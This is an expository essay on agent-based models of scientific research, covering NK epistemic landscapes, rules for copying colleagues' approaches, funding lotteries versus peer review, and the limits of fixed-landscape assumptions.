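The modeler usually draws the contributions at random, with a separate number for each combination of a choice and the K others it depends on. If K is 0, the better option for each choice is the same whatever the other choices are, so the landscape has one peak and anyone who makes improvements one at a time will reach it. If K is N − 1, changing one choice replaces every contribution, so an approach's score doesn't help predict its neighbors' scores. Between these extremes, neighbors tend to have similar scores, but there are many peaks. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) argues that this middle range can represent complex scientific problems, in which similar approaches are somewhat similar in value.

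### A discovery that doesn't transfer

Suppose psychologists studying pretend play must choose an age group (two-year-olds or five-year-olds), a setting (free play or a controlled experiment) and a method of analysis (detailed notes on each child or a statistical comparison of groups). K is 1, so the value of each choice depends on one other choice. The value of the age group depends on the setting, that of the setting on the analysis, and that of the analysis on the age group.

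Ben compares groups of five-year-olds at free play. He switches to a controlled experiment, and his score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Ana, who writes detailed notes on two-year-olds at free play, reads his paper and switches to an experiment too, but changes nothing else.

| | Age group | Setting | Analysis | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, free play | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ben, experiment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
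| Ana, free play | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Ana, experiment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Ana's score fell from 0.7 to 0.4, even though Ben's result is correct and she ran her experiment properly. Two-year-olds wander off during an experiment that five-year-olds will sit through, and Ana's notes suit free play better than an experiment designed to compare groups.

If Ana had adopted Ben's whole approach, she would have scored 0.8. She can't get there by making one improvement at a time, because her original approach is a local peak, where any single change lowers her score. Studying five-year-olds would lower it to 0.5, and either of the other changes would lower it to 0.4.

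### When everyone adopts every discovery

Alexander and colleagues used NK landscapes to test whether sharing discoveries helps. Each agent holds N beliefs, which range from general theory to details of laboratory technique. An agent working alone starts with random beliefs, reconsiders one at each step, and keeps the change if its score rises. In the sharing version, when one agent finds an improvement, all the others make the same change. Alexander and colleagues compare this to a community that publishes every experiment and always trusts the results. Like Ana, the agents copy each change without checking whether it suits their other beliefs.

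They ran 100 simulations of 1,000 steps for each combination of N and K. On *uncorrelated* landscapes, they drew the contributions at random. With N = 100 and K = 60, a complete list would have 100 × 2<sup>61</sup> entries, so they generated values only as needed. On *correlated* landscapes, a belief contributes more if the beliefs next to it in the list have the same value. The table shows average scores for N = 96 and, where they reported it, the average number of steps.

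| K | Uncorrelated, alone | Uncorrelated, sharing | Correlated, alone | Correlated, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.93 (998 steps) | 0.95 (278 steps) |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 (995 steps) | 0.93 (253 steps) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 (989 steps) | 0.92 (215 steps) |
| 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 (917 steps) | 0.97 (184 steps) |

On correlated landscapes, sharing made progress several times faster. On uncorrelated ones, Alexander and colleagues write that sharing made "absolutely no difference", but their figures show small gains when K is low. With 100 runs and a standard deviation of 0.02, a gain of 0.02 is very unlikely to be chance. They also warn that sharing can harm people when beliefs interact, as it harmed Ana, but the largest drop in their results is only 0.01.

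The benefit of sharing also differs less between the two kinds of landscape than it seems to. At K = 4, sharing raised the final score by 0.02 on both. It had a much larger effect on speed, but speed was reported only for correlated landscapes. A gain in speed can be missed when only final scores are compared. When K is 0, for instance, every agent can reach the only peak, whose height averages two-thirds, the mean of the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Agents scored about that much with or without sharing. But those who shared must have reached the peak sooner, since without interactions any change that helps one agent helps everyone who hasn't made it yet.

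The sharing rule probably explains why final scores hardly improved. Once an agent announces a change to a belief, every agent holds the same version of that belief. After enough announcements, the agents are nearly identical and all climb the same hill. They climb it quickly because many of them test changes at once, but there is little reason to expect that hill to be much higher than the one a single agent would have found.

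Alexander and colleagues conclude that social learning isn't always beneficial and that its value depends on the shape of the landscape, which scientists mostly don't know. Weisberg and Muldoon's two smooth hills are highly correlated, so they favor social learning from the outset. This is a good reason not to generalize from those hills, but much weaker evidence against learning from colleagues, because real scientists can try a borrowed technique and drop it if it doesn't work. The experiment also provides little evidence about cognitive diversity, since all the agents in a community follow the same rule.

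### Is a peak the solution to a problem?

Pöyhönen objects that Alexander and colleagues misinterpret what a landscape represents. An NK landscape usually represents the search for a solution to one problem, so a higher point is a better solution. On an epistemic landscape, he argues, the points are different approaches that complement each other, and the highest peak is only the most productive of them. A community that quickly gathers on the peak has therefore coordinated badly, even though it would score very well in the NK experiment.

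This is a fair objection to the scoring. If findings accumulate, the average height of the agents' positions leaves out how much of the topic they cover between them. But Ana's borrowed experiment would still be a poor fit, whether she was looking for one answer or adding to a body of findings. Pöyhönen accepts that parts of an approach often depend on each other, and gives the example of an experimental method that is useful only with a particular analysis and background theory. His agents avoid the problem because they head for a colleague's complete approach instead of borrowing one part of it.

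### Copying the best, or just something better

Wu's agents also copy complete approaches, and only from colleagues with higher scores, so copying never lowers an agent's score. The risk is that everyone adopts the same approach before anyone has found out where the alternatives lead.

Wu adapted a model that David Lazer and Allan Friedman published in 2007. Their agents search an NK landscape and can see only the approaches of the agents they are connected to. An earlier working paper by Lazer and Friedman, *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, describes the main result. On a complex problem, a network that spreads information efficiently does better in the short run and worse in the long run, because a slower network gives agents more time to explore. (Models of how scientists choose between theories have likewise found that sparse communication preserves diversity of belief, making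 a community slower to agree but more accurate.)

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copy the most successful colleague they can see. Wu kept this rule for one community and changed it for another:

- In the "best" community, an agent copies its highest-scoring contact.
- In the "better" community, an agent picks at random from all the contacts who score higher than it does, and copies that one.

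Suppose an agent with a score of 0.5 has four contacts, who score 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Under the "best" rule, it moves to 0.8. Under the "better" rule, it has a two-in-three chance of moving to 0.6 and a one-in-three chance of moving to 0.8, for an average of 0.67. The "better" rule gives the agent a lower average score in the short run, but it keeps some agents working on the approaches that score 0.6.

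Each community has 100 agents, and N is 20. Agents can copy every V rounds, where V ranges from 1 to 5. In the other rounds, or if no contact is doing better, an agent changes one randomly chosen part of its approach and keeps the change if its score rises. The two communities start with the same landscape, network and approaches, so only the copying rule differs. Wu ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

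The "best" community led early and usually agreed on an approach sooner, but the "better" community reached a higher average score. With K at 10, copying every third round and a 50% chance of a link from one agent to another, both had settled by round 30. With K at 5 and copying every fifth round, the "best" community's final score fell considerably as the network became denser, while the "better" community's score stayed high. This makes the "better" rule an attractive alternative to restricting communication, which is hard to do in real science and critics have called impractical.

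Wu's result depends on how often agents copy. The "better" community beat the "best" community in just over 74% of all combinations of settings, including every combination in which agents copied less than once a round. In all the exceptions, therefore, agents copied every round. Unless agents copied every round in more than half of all combinations, "best" must have done at least as well as "better" in most of the combinations where they did.

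Wu explains these failures with an example. Scientists start with three approaches, A, B and C, in ascending order of value. Small changes to B lead to a peak, D, and small changes to C lead to a higher peak, E. In the "best" community, everyone moves to C and eventually finds E. In the "better" community, some move to B and others to C. If those working on B reach D first, those working on C may switch to D, in which case nobody will find E. When copying is less frequent, both groups have time to reach their peaks before they compare results.

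In this example, the highest peak happens to be near the approach that looks best at the start. If E were near B instead, the "best" community would leave B the first time it copied and would probably miss E. The "better" rule protects a community against this, but only if agents work on their approaches for long enough to find the peaks nearby.

The benefit comes from coordination, not cognitive diversity, because all the agents in the "better" community follow the same rule. Wu also tried a mixed community in which 40% of agents followed the "better" rule and 60% the "best" rule. It did better than the "best" community but worse than the "better" one. The agents that copied the best had higher scores early on and finished on the same approach as everyone else, so they benefited from the others' exploration without having the others' lower early scores. A scientist who cares about her own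 success would therefore have reason to follow the "best" rule.

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who models scientific communities, has replicated most of Wu's results. However, Wu compared ways of copying without including a community that never copies, so the results don't show whether copying itself helps. In both of Wu's communities, everyone also ends up using the same approach. This is good if the problem has one answer, but Pöyhönen's objection applies if a topic needs several approaches at once.

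### What to find out before copying

A researcher who wants to borrow part of a solution most needs to know whether that part depends on parts she isn't going to borrow. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy*, simulated companies with 12 practices each. A company improved one practice at a time until it got stuck, and then copied some practices from the most successful of five companies. When practices interacted strongly (K = 10), copying three of them did more harm in the short run than copying none or almost all. A company could often reverse one or two bad changes, but was unlikely to reverse three or four. Copying ten practices worked best because most of the practices that depended on each other were copied together.

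If a problem divides into separate parts, a researcher can safely borrow one part from someone whose work is otherwise very different. Csaszar and Siggelkow suggest that the US government's prisoner transport system could probably copy American Airlines' engine maintenance, although they have little else in common. Alexander and colleagues also expect social learning to help with problems that can be divided, and with problems that need more skills than any one person has.

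How much a researcher should copy also depends on how much time she has. When Csaszar and Siggelkow let the strongly interacting companies run for 100 rounds instead of ten, copying an intermediate number of practices went from being the worst strategy to the best. It often made a company worse off at first, but it moved the company off its local peak, so further small changes could lead somewhere better. Similarly, if Ana copied Ben's experiment and age group but kept her notes, her score would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. Changing her analysis would then raise it to 0.8. This plan would be sensible if she had a five-year grant but risky if her contract ended in six months.

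The value of copying also depends on how similar the companies are. Csaszar and Siggelkow repeated the simulations with companies that could get different payoffs from the same practices. Copying nothing was best in the short run, but copying one to three practices helped in the long run, provided the company picked them from all 12 and not just from those that worked the same way in both companies. Copying helped because it got the company searching again, not because the borrowed practices were especially good.

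Researchers can also differ in what they want from an approach. In *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity*, Michelini and Osorio (2025) built an NK model in which agents may score the same approach differently. They cite the history of photosynthesis research, in which the chemist Justus von Liebig wanted to improve crops and Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde. In their simulations, communities with different standards did best when agents communicated constantly and reported every approach they had explored, including those they had rejected, because an approach that failed for one agent could suit another. Frequent sharing is probably less risky in such a community, since agents who want different things are less likely to converge quickly on the same approach. A researcher with unusual goals therefore has good reason to read about ideas that others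 have discarded.

Scientists can't see the whole landscape, so they can't calculate how much to copy, but they can test some of the interactions near their own approach. Before switching to experiments, Ana could run a small pilot with her two-year-olds and another with five-year-olds. If the experiment worked with only one of the groups, she would know that the setting and the age group had to change together. The pilots would not show whether an even better approach existed elsewhere, and if all her colleagues had already adopted Ben's approach, nobody else would be looking for one.

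## Should grants go to the best-rated proposals or be drawn by lot?

A funder that could recognize good projects anywhere on the landscape should fund the best ones. In the models, a lottery becomes worth considering when reviewers can judge only work that resembles what they already know. Even then, a lottery may not be the best option, because in a later model giving every scientist a little money usually works as well or better.

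In most of the models so far, scientists choose what to work on. Avin, in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, objects that there isn't enough money for every project and aspiring researcher, so funders largely decide which research gets done.

The dispute over how funders should choose proposals is older than the epistemic landscape models. Michael Polanyi argued in 1962 that the more original a proposal is, the harder it is to judge its plausibility. He wanted peer review to favor plausibility and keep out cranks, even if science occasionally lost a good idea. Gillies (2014), in *Selecting applications for funding*, argues for choosing at random because he thinks missing a rare and highly original project harms science much more than sometimes funding a bad one.

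### How a funder enters the model

Avin kept Weisberg and Muldoon's kind of map but made each patch a project that needs a grant. A simulation runs for 50 one-year cycles, and a grant lasts two to seven years. Every scientist stays on a patch until the grant ends, adds the patch's significance to the community's total, and then proposes the most significant adjoining patch. The scientists don't react to each other's results.

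Each year, the funding round works like this:

1. Scientists whose grants have just ended join a pool of applicants.
2. Newcomers fill up the pool, each proposing a project at a random place on the map.
3. The funder picks as many applicants as there were grants ending. The others leave the simulation.

The funder controls the search by choosing who may continue and which newcomers may start, but it can't tell anyone where to search. A 100-by-100 map has 100 hills and 50 scientists. About ten grants end each year, so about ten of 50 applicants succeed. In 50 years the community finishes roughly 500 of the 10,000 possible projects.

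Avin compared five funding rules:

- *Best* funds the most significant projects anywhere on the map. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- *Best visible* also funds the most significant projects, but only among those close to a current or past project. This is Avin's version of peer review.
- *Lotto* draws at random from the whole pool.
- *Oldboys* renews every grant and admits no newcomers.
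- *Triage* gives half the grants by the best-visible rule and draws the other half from projects that reviewers can't see.

Reviewers can see two patches in every direction from each funded project, an area of 21 patches, so 50 scattered scientists make at most about a tenth of the map visible at the start. Reviewers judge projects inside the visible area perfectly and cannot judge those outside it. Real reviewers are worse than this on familiar topics and probably better on unfamiliar ones.

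### A landscape that changes with each discovery

Three processes change the map as research goes on. A finished project drops to zero significance, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. A major discovery, meaning a project worth more than 70% of the map's maximum height, makes similar projects less significant. It also creates a new hill at a random place, representing a line of research the discovery has opened up.

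These processes penalize crowding. If four groups are working on similar projects and one makes a breakthrough, the other three have to finish projects that are now worth less than when they started, while the new opportunity is probably somewhere else.

When Avin included only the first process, *best* outperformed the other rules, by margins that varied with map size. With all three processes on large maps, *lotto* and *triage* did about as well as *best*, and *lotto* did much better than *best visible*. The choice of rule mattered on maps of 100 by 100 and above. Each average comes from only five runs, so small differences between rules mean little.

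Drawing lots could match *best*, even though *best* chooses projects by exactly what they would be worth if finished today. Projects take years, and a rival's breakthrough may make one less valuable before it is finished. *Best* probably also sends scientists to the same few hills of the landscape.

An earlier version of the work, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, shows the effect of map size more starkly. On a 50-by-50 map, *lotto* did slightly worse than *oldboys* and *best visible* because it ignored useful information. On a 500-by-500 map, it did far better than both, though still worse than *best*. The paper's explanation is that new hills on a large map usually appear where reviewers can't see them.

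That explanation fits the earlier experiments, in which the number of scientists grew more slowly than the map, so reviewers saw a smaller share of a large map. In the later version, the number of scientists grows in proportion to the map, so the visible share should start out about the same at every size. Avin still writes that explorers matter more when there is more landscape per scientist. This may be true, but the later experiments hold that ratio constant, so it does not fully explain the effect of map size in them.

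Avin argues that 10,000 projects is, if anything, too few to represent the proposals one large funding panel considers, such as all searches for new cancer therapies, though it would be too many for a narrow specialty. The model's case for a lottery therefore applies to broad programs.

### Why reviewers who know only familiar territory fund too little exploration

Suppose the best hill that reviewers can see still offers projects worth 40. A new hill with projects worth 90 has appeared, but its nearest patch is 12 patches from any funded project. A newcomer proposes to work there. Reviewers can't judge her proposal, so they reject it under the best-visible rule. They learn only from projects they fund, so rejecting it also keeps them from finding out about the hill.

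Reviewers could bring the hill into view gradually with five successive grants, each to a project two patches farther out than the last. But if the land in between is poor, each of those projects would lose to a competing project worth 40. Each decision is reasonable given what the reviewers can see, but together the decisions keep the community on the old hill until little is left there.

A lottery gives the newcomer a one-in-five chance of a grant. If she wins, reviewers can see the area around her project, and under *triage* they can then send other scientists to work near it. *Triage* therefore combines searching and following up, much as Thoma's mixture of explorers and extractors does.

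It therefore matters how far real reviewers can see. Avin estimates this from a 2016 study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, who compared the key terms in research proposals with those in earlier literature. Proposals scored highest when about half their terms were new, and scores dropped steeply when more than 70% were new. Avin infers that projects on neighboring patches are 50% to 70% similar, and that projects two patches apart are 25% to 50% similar.

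For three patches, Avin gives 6% to 25% and concludes that peer review would effectively never fund a project that far from past work. But cubing the one-patch figures gives 13% to 34%, and Avin's range is what four patches would give. Some projects three patches away might therefore get funded. This correction does little to weaken the case for lotteries, because on a 150-by-150 map *lotto* beat *best visible* when reviewers could see two or three patches, and *triage* kept a lead even when they could see four or five.

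A funder might accept slower progress in return for fewer wasted grants. When the only change was that finished projects lost their value, *best visible* guaranteed a better minimum result than *lotto*, but this advantage was small when all three processes operated. *Best visible* also renewed many more grants than *lotto*. But *best* renewed few, presumably because the most significant project available is seldom next to one just finished. A high renewal rate therefore doesn't indicate good selection in this model.

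Harnagel (2018), in *A Mid-Level Approach to Modeling Scientific Communities*, used data from scientific publications and empirical studies of peer review to make such a model less speculative. On a landscape that changes over time, pure and modified lotteries performed comparably to perfect selection. This makes it less likely that Avin's result depends on arbitrary settings, although calibration alone doesn't make a model fit to guide policy. Harnagel concludes only that randomness is worth exploring further in pilot studies.

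### Do lotteries work, or do newcomers?

Newcomers make up about four-fifths of Avin's applicants each year, so in *lotto* they receive about four-fifths of the grants. Since these newcomers come from random places on the map, the rule replaces most of the community with outsiders every few years. Real applicants, however, mostly come from existing labs and propose something related to what they learned there.

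In *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, Sakamoto (2023) built a model to find out how much this matters. The model also includes *baseline funding*, which gives every scientist the same modest sum without competition, as some universities do with block grants.

Twenty scientists share 50 units of money per round, and exploring one patch costs one unit on average. The funder divides part of the money among the five scientists who discovered the most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five scientists drawn by lot or to all 20 equally. A scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves. Her replacement either comes from another discipline and starts at a random place, or comes from a lab in the field and starts where an existing scientist is working.

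If all newcomers came from other disciplines, as in Avin's model, communities did best when 60% to 80% of the money went to the top performers. It made little difference whether the funder distributed the rest by lottery or shared it equally as baseline funding. If all newcomers came from labs in the field, adding a lottery didn't help, because communities did better when top performers got all the money. Baseline funding worked much better than the lottery, and with it the best long-run share for top performers was only 20% to 40%.

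Baseline funding helps because it gives scientists time to cross poor ground. Sakamoto calculates how long a new scientist lasts in a region where she can't win competitive money. If α is the chance that she does no research in a round, she can expect to last

τ = (1 − α²) / (α²(1 − α)) rounds.

Suppose the funder gives out 30 of the 50 units without competition. In a lottery, five winners get 6 units each and everyone else gets nothing, so α is about 0.75 and an unproven scientist lasts about three rounds. If all 20 scientists get 1.5 units each, α falls to about 0.22 and she lasts about 25 rounds. Both schemes spend the same amount on unproven scientists, but under the lottery most of them leave before they reach a hill.

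When fewer than about 20% of newcomers came from outside the field, baseline funding did clearly better than the lottery. Above that, the lottery did very slightly better. Sakamoto concludes that baseline funding is the better general policy, since nobody knows the real percentage for a given field.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions that favor baseline funding. The first is that money is divisible, so 20 small sums buy as much research as five large ones. Sakamoto acknowledges that in practice a very small grant may not pay for any research. The second is that the lottery is held every round, and a researcher's career ends after two idle rounds. Prizes that lasted several rounds would give winners longer to search, much as Avin's grants do. Sakamoto's results still show that Avin's lottery needs a supply of outsiders, which a funder can't create just by drawing lots among the usual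 applicants.

### Can reviewers recognize good proposals?

If review scores were mostly noise, choosing by lottery would sacrifice little. Sakamoto describes an Australian study by Nicholas Graves and colleagues, who resampled reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panel decisions for each proposal. Of 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 would have won it every time. The slides for *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* give Australian figures for all applications, of which 9% always succeeded, 29% sometimes did, and 61% never did.

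These figures show a lot of luck near the cutoff but considerable agreement about the rest. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of 130,000 successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health, in which better scores went with more publications, citations and patents. A later reanalysis by Ferric Fang and colleagues, limited to the best-scoring grants, found that scores predicted productivity poorly. Both findings can be true if reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can't rank the strong ones.

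That is the usual argument for a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers reject the clearly weak proposals and the funder draws lots among the rest. In some versions, the clearly outstanding proposals are funded without entering the draw. *Funding Research Randomly* (2026) compares partial lotteries with ordinary peer review and a pure lottery, and finds trade-offs between choosing the best applications, keeping costs low, being impartial and being fair. A related post, Justice Everywhere's *Funding Research Randomly*, argues that a pure lottery would make science less likely to fund the best research. A pure lottery may also be unfair, because it gives excellent and poor applications the same chance. Here the post draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. This objection is much weaker when lots are drawn only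 among proposals that reviewers can't tell apart.

A partial lottery deals with noise, but it doesn't solve the problem in Avin's model. Avin's reviewers all reject the same unfamiliar projects, so those projects would never pass the threshold and enter the draw. *Triage* instead draws lots among the projects that reviewers can't judge and uses their judgment for the rest. The 61% of Australian applications that never succeeded may be mostly weak, but agreement among reviewers can't show that, because they may share a blind spot. According to the slides, Katalin Karikó, who wanted to use messenger RNA as a medicine, once applied for a program that had funding for six of its seven applicants, and hers was the only proposal rejected.

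### Is any project too novel to judge?

Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, criticizes both arguments for lotteries: that some projects are too original to evaluate, and that many are equally good. In Bedessem's view, each project belongs to a network of technical, experimental and theoretical aims, and is more valuable the more of them it serves. For example, a virologist who develops a way of purifying viral proteins may also help someone looking for new antibiotics.

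Bedessem's historical example is George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on bread mold in the early 1940s. They wanted to know how genes are related to enzymes, but they chose growth media lacking vitamins that mattered to food companies, so their experiments served genetics, biochemistry and industry. If most projects have connections like these, few are too isolated to assess, and someone who traced the connections could often rank projects that look equally good.

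This argument works better against the claim that novel projects are *impossible* to judge than against Avin's model. The model requires only that reviewers in practice tend to reject such projects, and Boudreau and colleagues' data suggest that they do. Bedessem agrees that small panels miss many connections, and so proposes a vote instead of peer review or a lottery. Researchers, and perhaps members of the public, would each list the projects they want to support, and the projects with the most votes would be funded.

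On an epistemic landscape, thousands of voters would together see more than a panel does. But a project that only three people can appreciate would still get three votes, and Bedessem admits that some rare subjects could disappear if they failed to show their value to other fields. Voting might therefore make up for what a panel doesn't know, but make exploration harder for anyone whose work doesn't have supporters yet.

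### The cost of competing

Avin's and Sakamoto's main models both leave out the time scientists spend on applications. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) focuses on this time, using the economic theory of contests. In an ordinary contest, the organizer wants what the competitors make. The University of Washington (2019) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a $1 million competition for a better way to predict viewers' film ratings, which gave Netflix a useful algorithm. A funder has no use for the proposals themselves, so the time spent on them is mostly lost to science.

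Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 similar labs compete for ten grants, each of which pays for 50 weeks of research. A lab with a 10% chance of winning can justify spending up to five weeks on its proposal, and competition from the other labs pushes it towards that limit. If all 100 labs spend five weeks, they use up 500 weeks of research time, as much as the ten grants pay for.

Gross and Bergstrom find that the wasted effort can be comparable to the scientific value of the research a program supports, especially when it funds only a small share of applicants. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they may put in even more effort, and the program can do science more harm than good. In a real example from the lottery slides, a single $25,000 fellowship attracted 160 applications. The applicants as a group lost out if each spent more than about $156 worth of time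 applying.

A partial lottery should reduce wasted effort, because once a proposal is good enough to enter the draw, further polishing gains nothing. But Sakamoto cites a 2020 survey of applicants to New Zealand's Health Research Council that found they spent as much time on proposals after the council introduced a lottery as before. They may still have worked hard to pass the threshold. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser argue that lotteries save the cost of evaluation but may not encourage people to submit better proposals.

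### Review and risk

The same two researchers who modeled grant contests argued in 2021 that reviewing a study before it is run discourages risk in a way that reviewing it afterwards doesn't. Imagine a scientist who is 80% sure that a neglected treatment works, while her colleagues put the chance at 5%. If she runs the study and is right, the result will surprise them and a journal will want to publish it. But she can benefit from what she knows only if someone funds the study first, and a grant panel made up of those colleagues would expect it to fail.

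The way panels combine scores can make this worse. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, note that agencies typically use a simple average. A proposal that gets a 9 from one reviewer and a 3 from another averages 6, so it loses to a proposal that both give 7, even if the first reviewer has seen something important. One remedy is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) draws on public records of a scientific review process and favors giving extra money to the runners-up instead.

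### What real lotteries can show

New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced its lottery in 2013. The lottery slides list other funders that have used one, including the Volkswagen Foundation, the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy. Funding lotteries vary widely in how much they leave to chance. A funder that draws lots only to break ties at the cutoff will choose nearly the same projects as before, while one that draws among all acceptable proposals may choose quite different ones.

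The New Zealand survey measured applicants' attitudes and the time they spent applying. These outcomes, like changes in who applies or wins, matter for running a grant program but don't show whether science discovers more. A more varied group of grant holders might explore more of the landscape, but testing this would require comparing their projects with each other and with earlier work.

Lotteries make it easier to measure what a grant achieves. Among proposals that enter the same draw with equal chances, winners and losers differ only by luck, so a funder can compare their later publications to see the effect of the grant. This comparison doesn't show whether the lottery selected better projects than a panel would have. To test that, a funder could randomly divide similar applications into two groups, let a panel choose from one, draw lots in the other, and compare the results.

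Even this experiment could miss much of a lottery's benefit if it only counted citations to each winner's own papers after three years. Avin's lottery does well because some winners reveal hills that other scientists then work on, and the resulting gains appear in those scientists' projects. A better test would track, over a longer period, how many new lines of research each group started and how many other researchers took them up. It would also have to include proposals that reviewers consider too unfamiliar to judge, because Avin's model predicts the largest gain for those.

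## Is a fixed landscape a fair picture of research?

A fixed landscape is a reasonable picture of research on a narrow topic over a short period, if researchers agree on what matters and can trust the first result from each approach. Much research probably doesn't meet these conditions. This is a bigger problem for some claims than for others, because only some results depend on a particular simplification.

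### Does an approach have one fixed value?

On Weisberg and Muldoon's map, the height of each patch is set at the start and doesn't change, whatever scientists do. Fixed fitness landscapes in biology have the same problem, because how well a gene serves an organism often depends on which genes the rest of the population carries. Alexander and colleagues call the assumption of fixed heights "highly dubious", but they keep it to examine the original model on its own terms.

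Research on artificial DNA illustrates the problem. One group computed how stable the new building blocks were, and those calculations became more important once another group had made the molecules, so work on one patch of the landscape raised the height of another.

Weisberg defends the fixed map as a record of the results that would follow if any competent scientist carried out a given investigation. This is a good defense of fixed results but a weaker one of fixed significance, because how much a result matters can depend on what else is known. Later models let approaches run out, or let a discovery create a new hill at a random place. Neither change allows one group's work to make a particular related approach more valuable. If approaches often make each other more valuable, a cluster of researchers could achieve more than the same number spread out, and the case for avoiding other people's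 work would be weaker.

A single landscape also requires everyone to rank approaches alike. Pöyhönen accepts this as an idealization because it lets the whole community share one map. Any rule that sends an agent to a colleague's better patch depends on this shared ranking, since the patch has to be better for the agent too. Any score for the community as a whole also depends on it. A maverick's avoidance of visited patches depends on it much less, because a maverick can avoid a patch without knowing what anyone found there.

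The standard defense comes from Philip Kitcher, who held that a question is significant if answering it helps to uncover the structure of the world, or at least to organize our experience of it. Researchers with different tastes could share that standard, especially on a narrow topic. But when they do disagree, they will tend to spread out even if none of them is trying to be original. A model without disagreement may therefore exaggerate how much a community needs mavericks. (Michelini and Osorio's model, in which agents score the same approach differently, shows that modelers can do without the assumption.)

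### When the first visitor is wrong

In the original model, one visit to a patch reveals its full value. Weisberg assumes that all the scientists are talented enough to obtain whatever truths an approach can yield. The model therefore leaves out both bad luck and lack of skill. For example, the first lab to run a controlled experiment with five-year-olds might happen to recruit a restless group and report that the approach yields almost nothing, when it is the best one on the map.

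Alexander and colleagues describe how such a mistake could affect mavericks. In their example, agents sometimes misjudge the patch they are on and publish the wrong value. Others accept that value unless they visit the patch themselves, in which case they may see the correct one. Mavericks avoid patches that others have visited, so they could miss the peak for a very long time. Alexander and colleagues did not simulate this, but they expect that mavericks could do badly if errors were common enough.

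Followers wouldn't correct the mistake either. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited patch only if its reported significance exceeds that of the follower's own patch. An overrated patch would attract followers, who could then discover the error, but an underrated one would attract nobody who relied on the literature. A control might land on it by accident and measure it again. Observation error is therefore a reason to want some scientists who ignore what others have tried, as opposed to scientists who avoid it.

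The damage would depend on the shape of the landscape. By Weisberg and Muldoon's formula, the best patch beside the taller summit is about 2% lower than the summit, so mavericks who skipped the summit would lose very little. On a rugged landscape, an isolated peak might have no patch of similar height nearby. The usual score would also not show the loss, because a peak counts as found once any agent has reached it, even if that agent reported it as worthless.

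### Approaches that need repeated trials

Philosophers usually study unreliable results with a different kind of model, the *two-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine. Agents choose repeatedly between two options without knowing which succeeds more often. The success rates may be as close as 0.5 and 0.501, so a single agent can't collect enough data to tell them apart. Huang (2023) points out in *Landscapes and Bandits* that the two kinds of model are extremes of the same problem. A landscape has many options and exact results, while a bandit has two options and noisy results. Huang's model combines many options with noisy results.

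The model has 2,000 locations arranged in a ring, each with a true value between 1 and 100. A team of nine agents searches the ring, and each agent has a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the list 1, 6, 3 checks the location one step ahead, then six steps, then three, and starts the list again. It moves whenever the new location seems better and stops when none of its three steps leads to one that does. The team then gathers at the location it rates highest and searches again from there, until it can find nothing better.

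An agent at a location with true value μ gets a reading drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If two agents get readings of 45 and 49 at the same location, the team values it at the average, 47. When σ is 8, averaging four independent readings reduces the typical error from about 8 points to about 4.

An agent accepts the reading of a teammate it trusts, but rechecks a location if only agents it doesn't trust have been there. When all the agents trusted each other, none of them rechecked anything, and more noise made the results worse. Huang then divided the team into three groups of three, whose members trusted only their own group, and some noise improved the results. On one of the smoother landscapes, scores rose with noise until σ was about 8 and then fell.

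Huang argues that teams do better with some noise than with none because agents who recheck the same location see different numbers and go different ways, so the team explores more. This explanation is convincing. Better averages can't account for the benefit, because every reading is already exact when there is no noise.

Huang also compared teams of the nine best individual searchers ("expert teams") with teams chosen at random. The best searchers resembled each other, so an expert team typically had about 6 of the 12 step sizes among its members. A random team had about 11 and could therefore reach more places. Expert teams visited the same places more often, which gave them more accurate estimates when members didn't simply accept each other's readings, so distrust helped them more than it helped random teams. Without noise, expert teams did better on smooth landscapes and random teams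 did better on rugged ones. As noise increased, the range of landscapes on which expert teams did better shrank.

Huang's model has no mavericks, so it doesn't directly test what Alexander and colleagues describe. But full trust resembles the mavericks' rule in that nobody revisits a location, and under full trust noise was only harmful. This supports the suspicion that avoiding other people's work is risky when results are unreliable. The model can't be used to work out how much rechecking a community should do, because its agents can search as often as they like, while a real lab that repeats a colleague's study gives up the chance to run another. Huang lists the unlimited searching among the model's limits, along with its omission of the harms of distrust, such as poorer communication.

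### Distances and dimensions

As Alexander and colleagues point out, a landscape strictly specifies only which approaches are neighbors, so the number of steps between two approaches on a grid may mean nothing. Weisberg and Muldoon's followers and mavericks don't need distances, because they look only at neighboring patches. But Thoma's explorers need them to find the patch farthest from other people's work, and Pöyhönen's social learners use them to divide the gain from a colleague's approach by the number of steps to reach it.

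Aydinonat and colleagues list among the original model's premises that scientists can change their approach only gradually, so distance on the grid could represent the effort of switching. But that effort depends on who is switching and in which direction. A psychologist who runs experiments might add some free-play observation within a week, while a colleague who has only ever observed might need a year to learn experimental design. The grid makes both moves the same length for everyone. Lu Hong and Scott Page avoided this problem in a 2004 model by giving each agent its own way of describing the options, so an approach that is a small change for one agent can be a large one for another.

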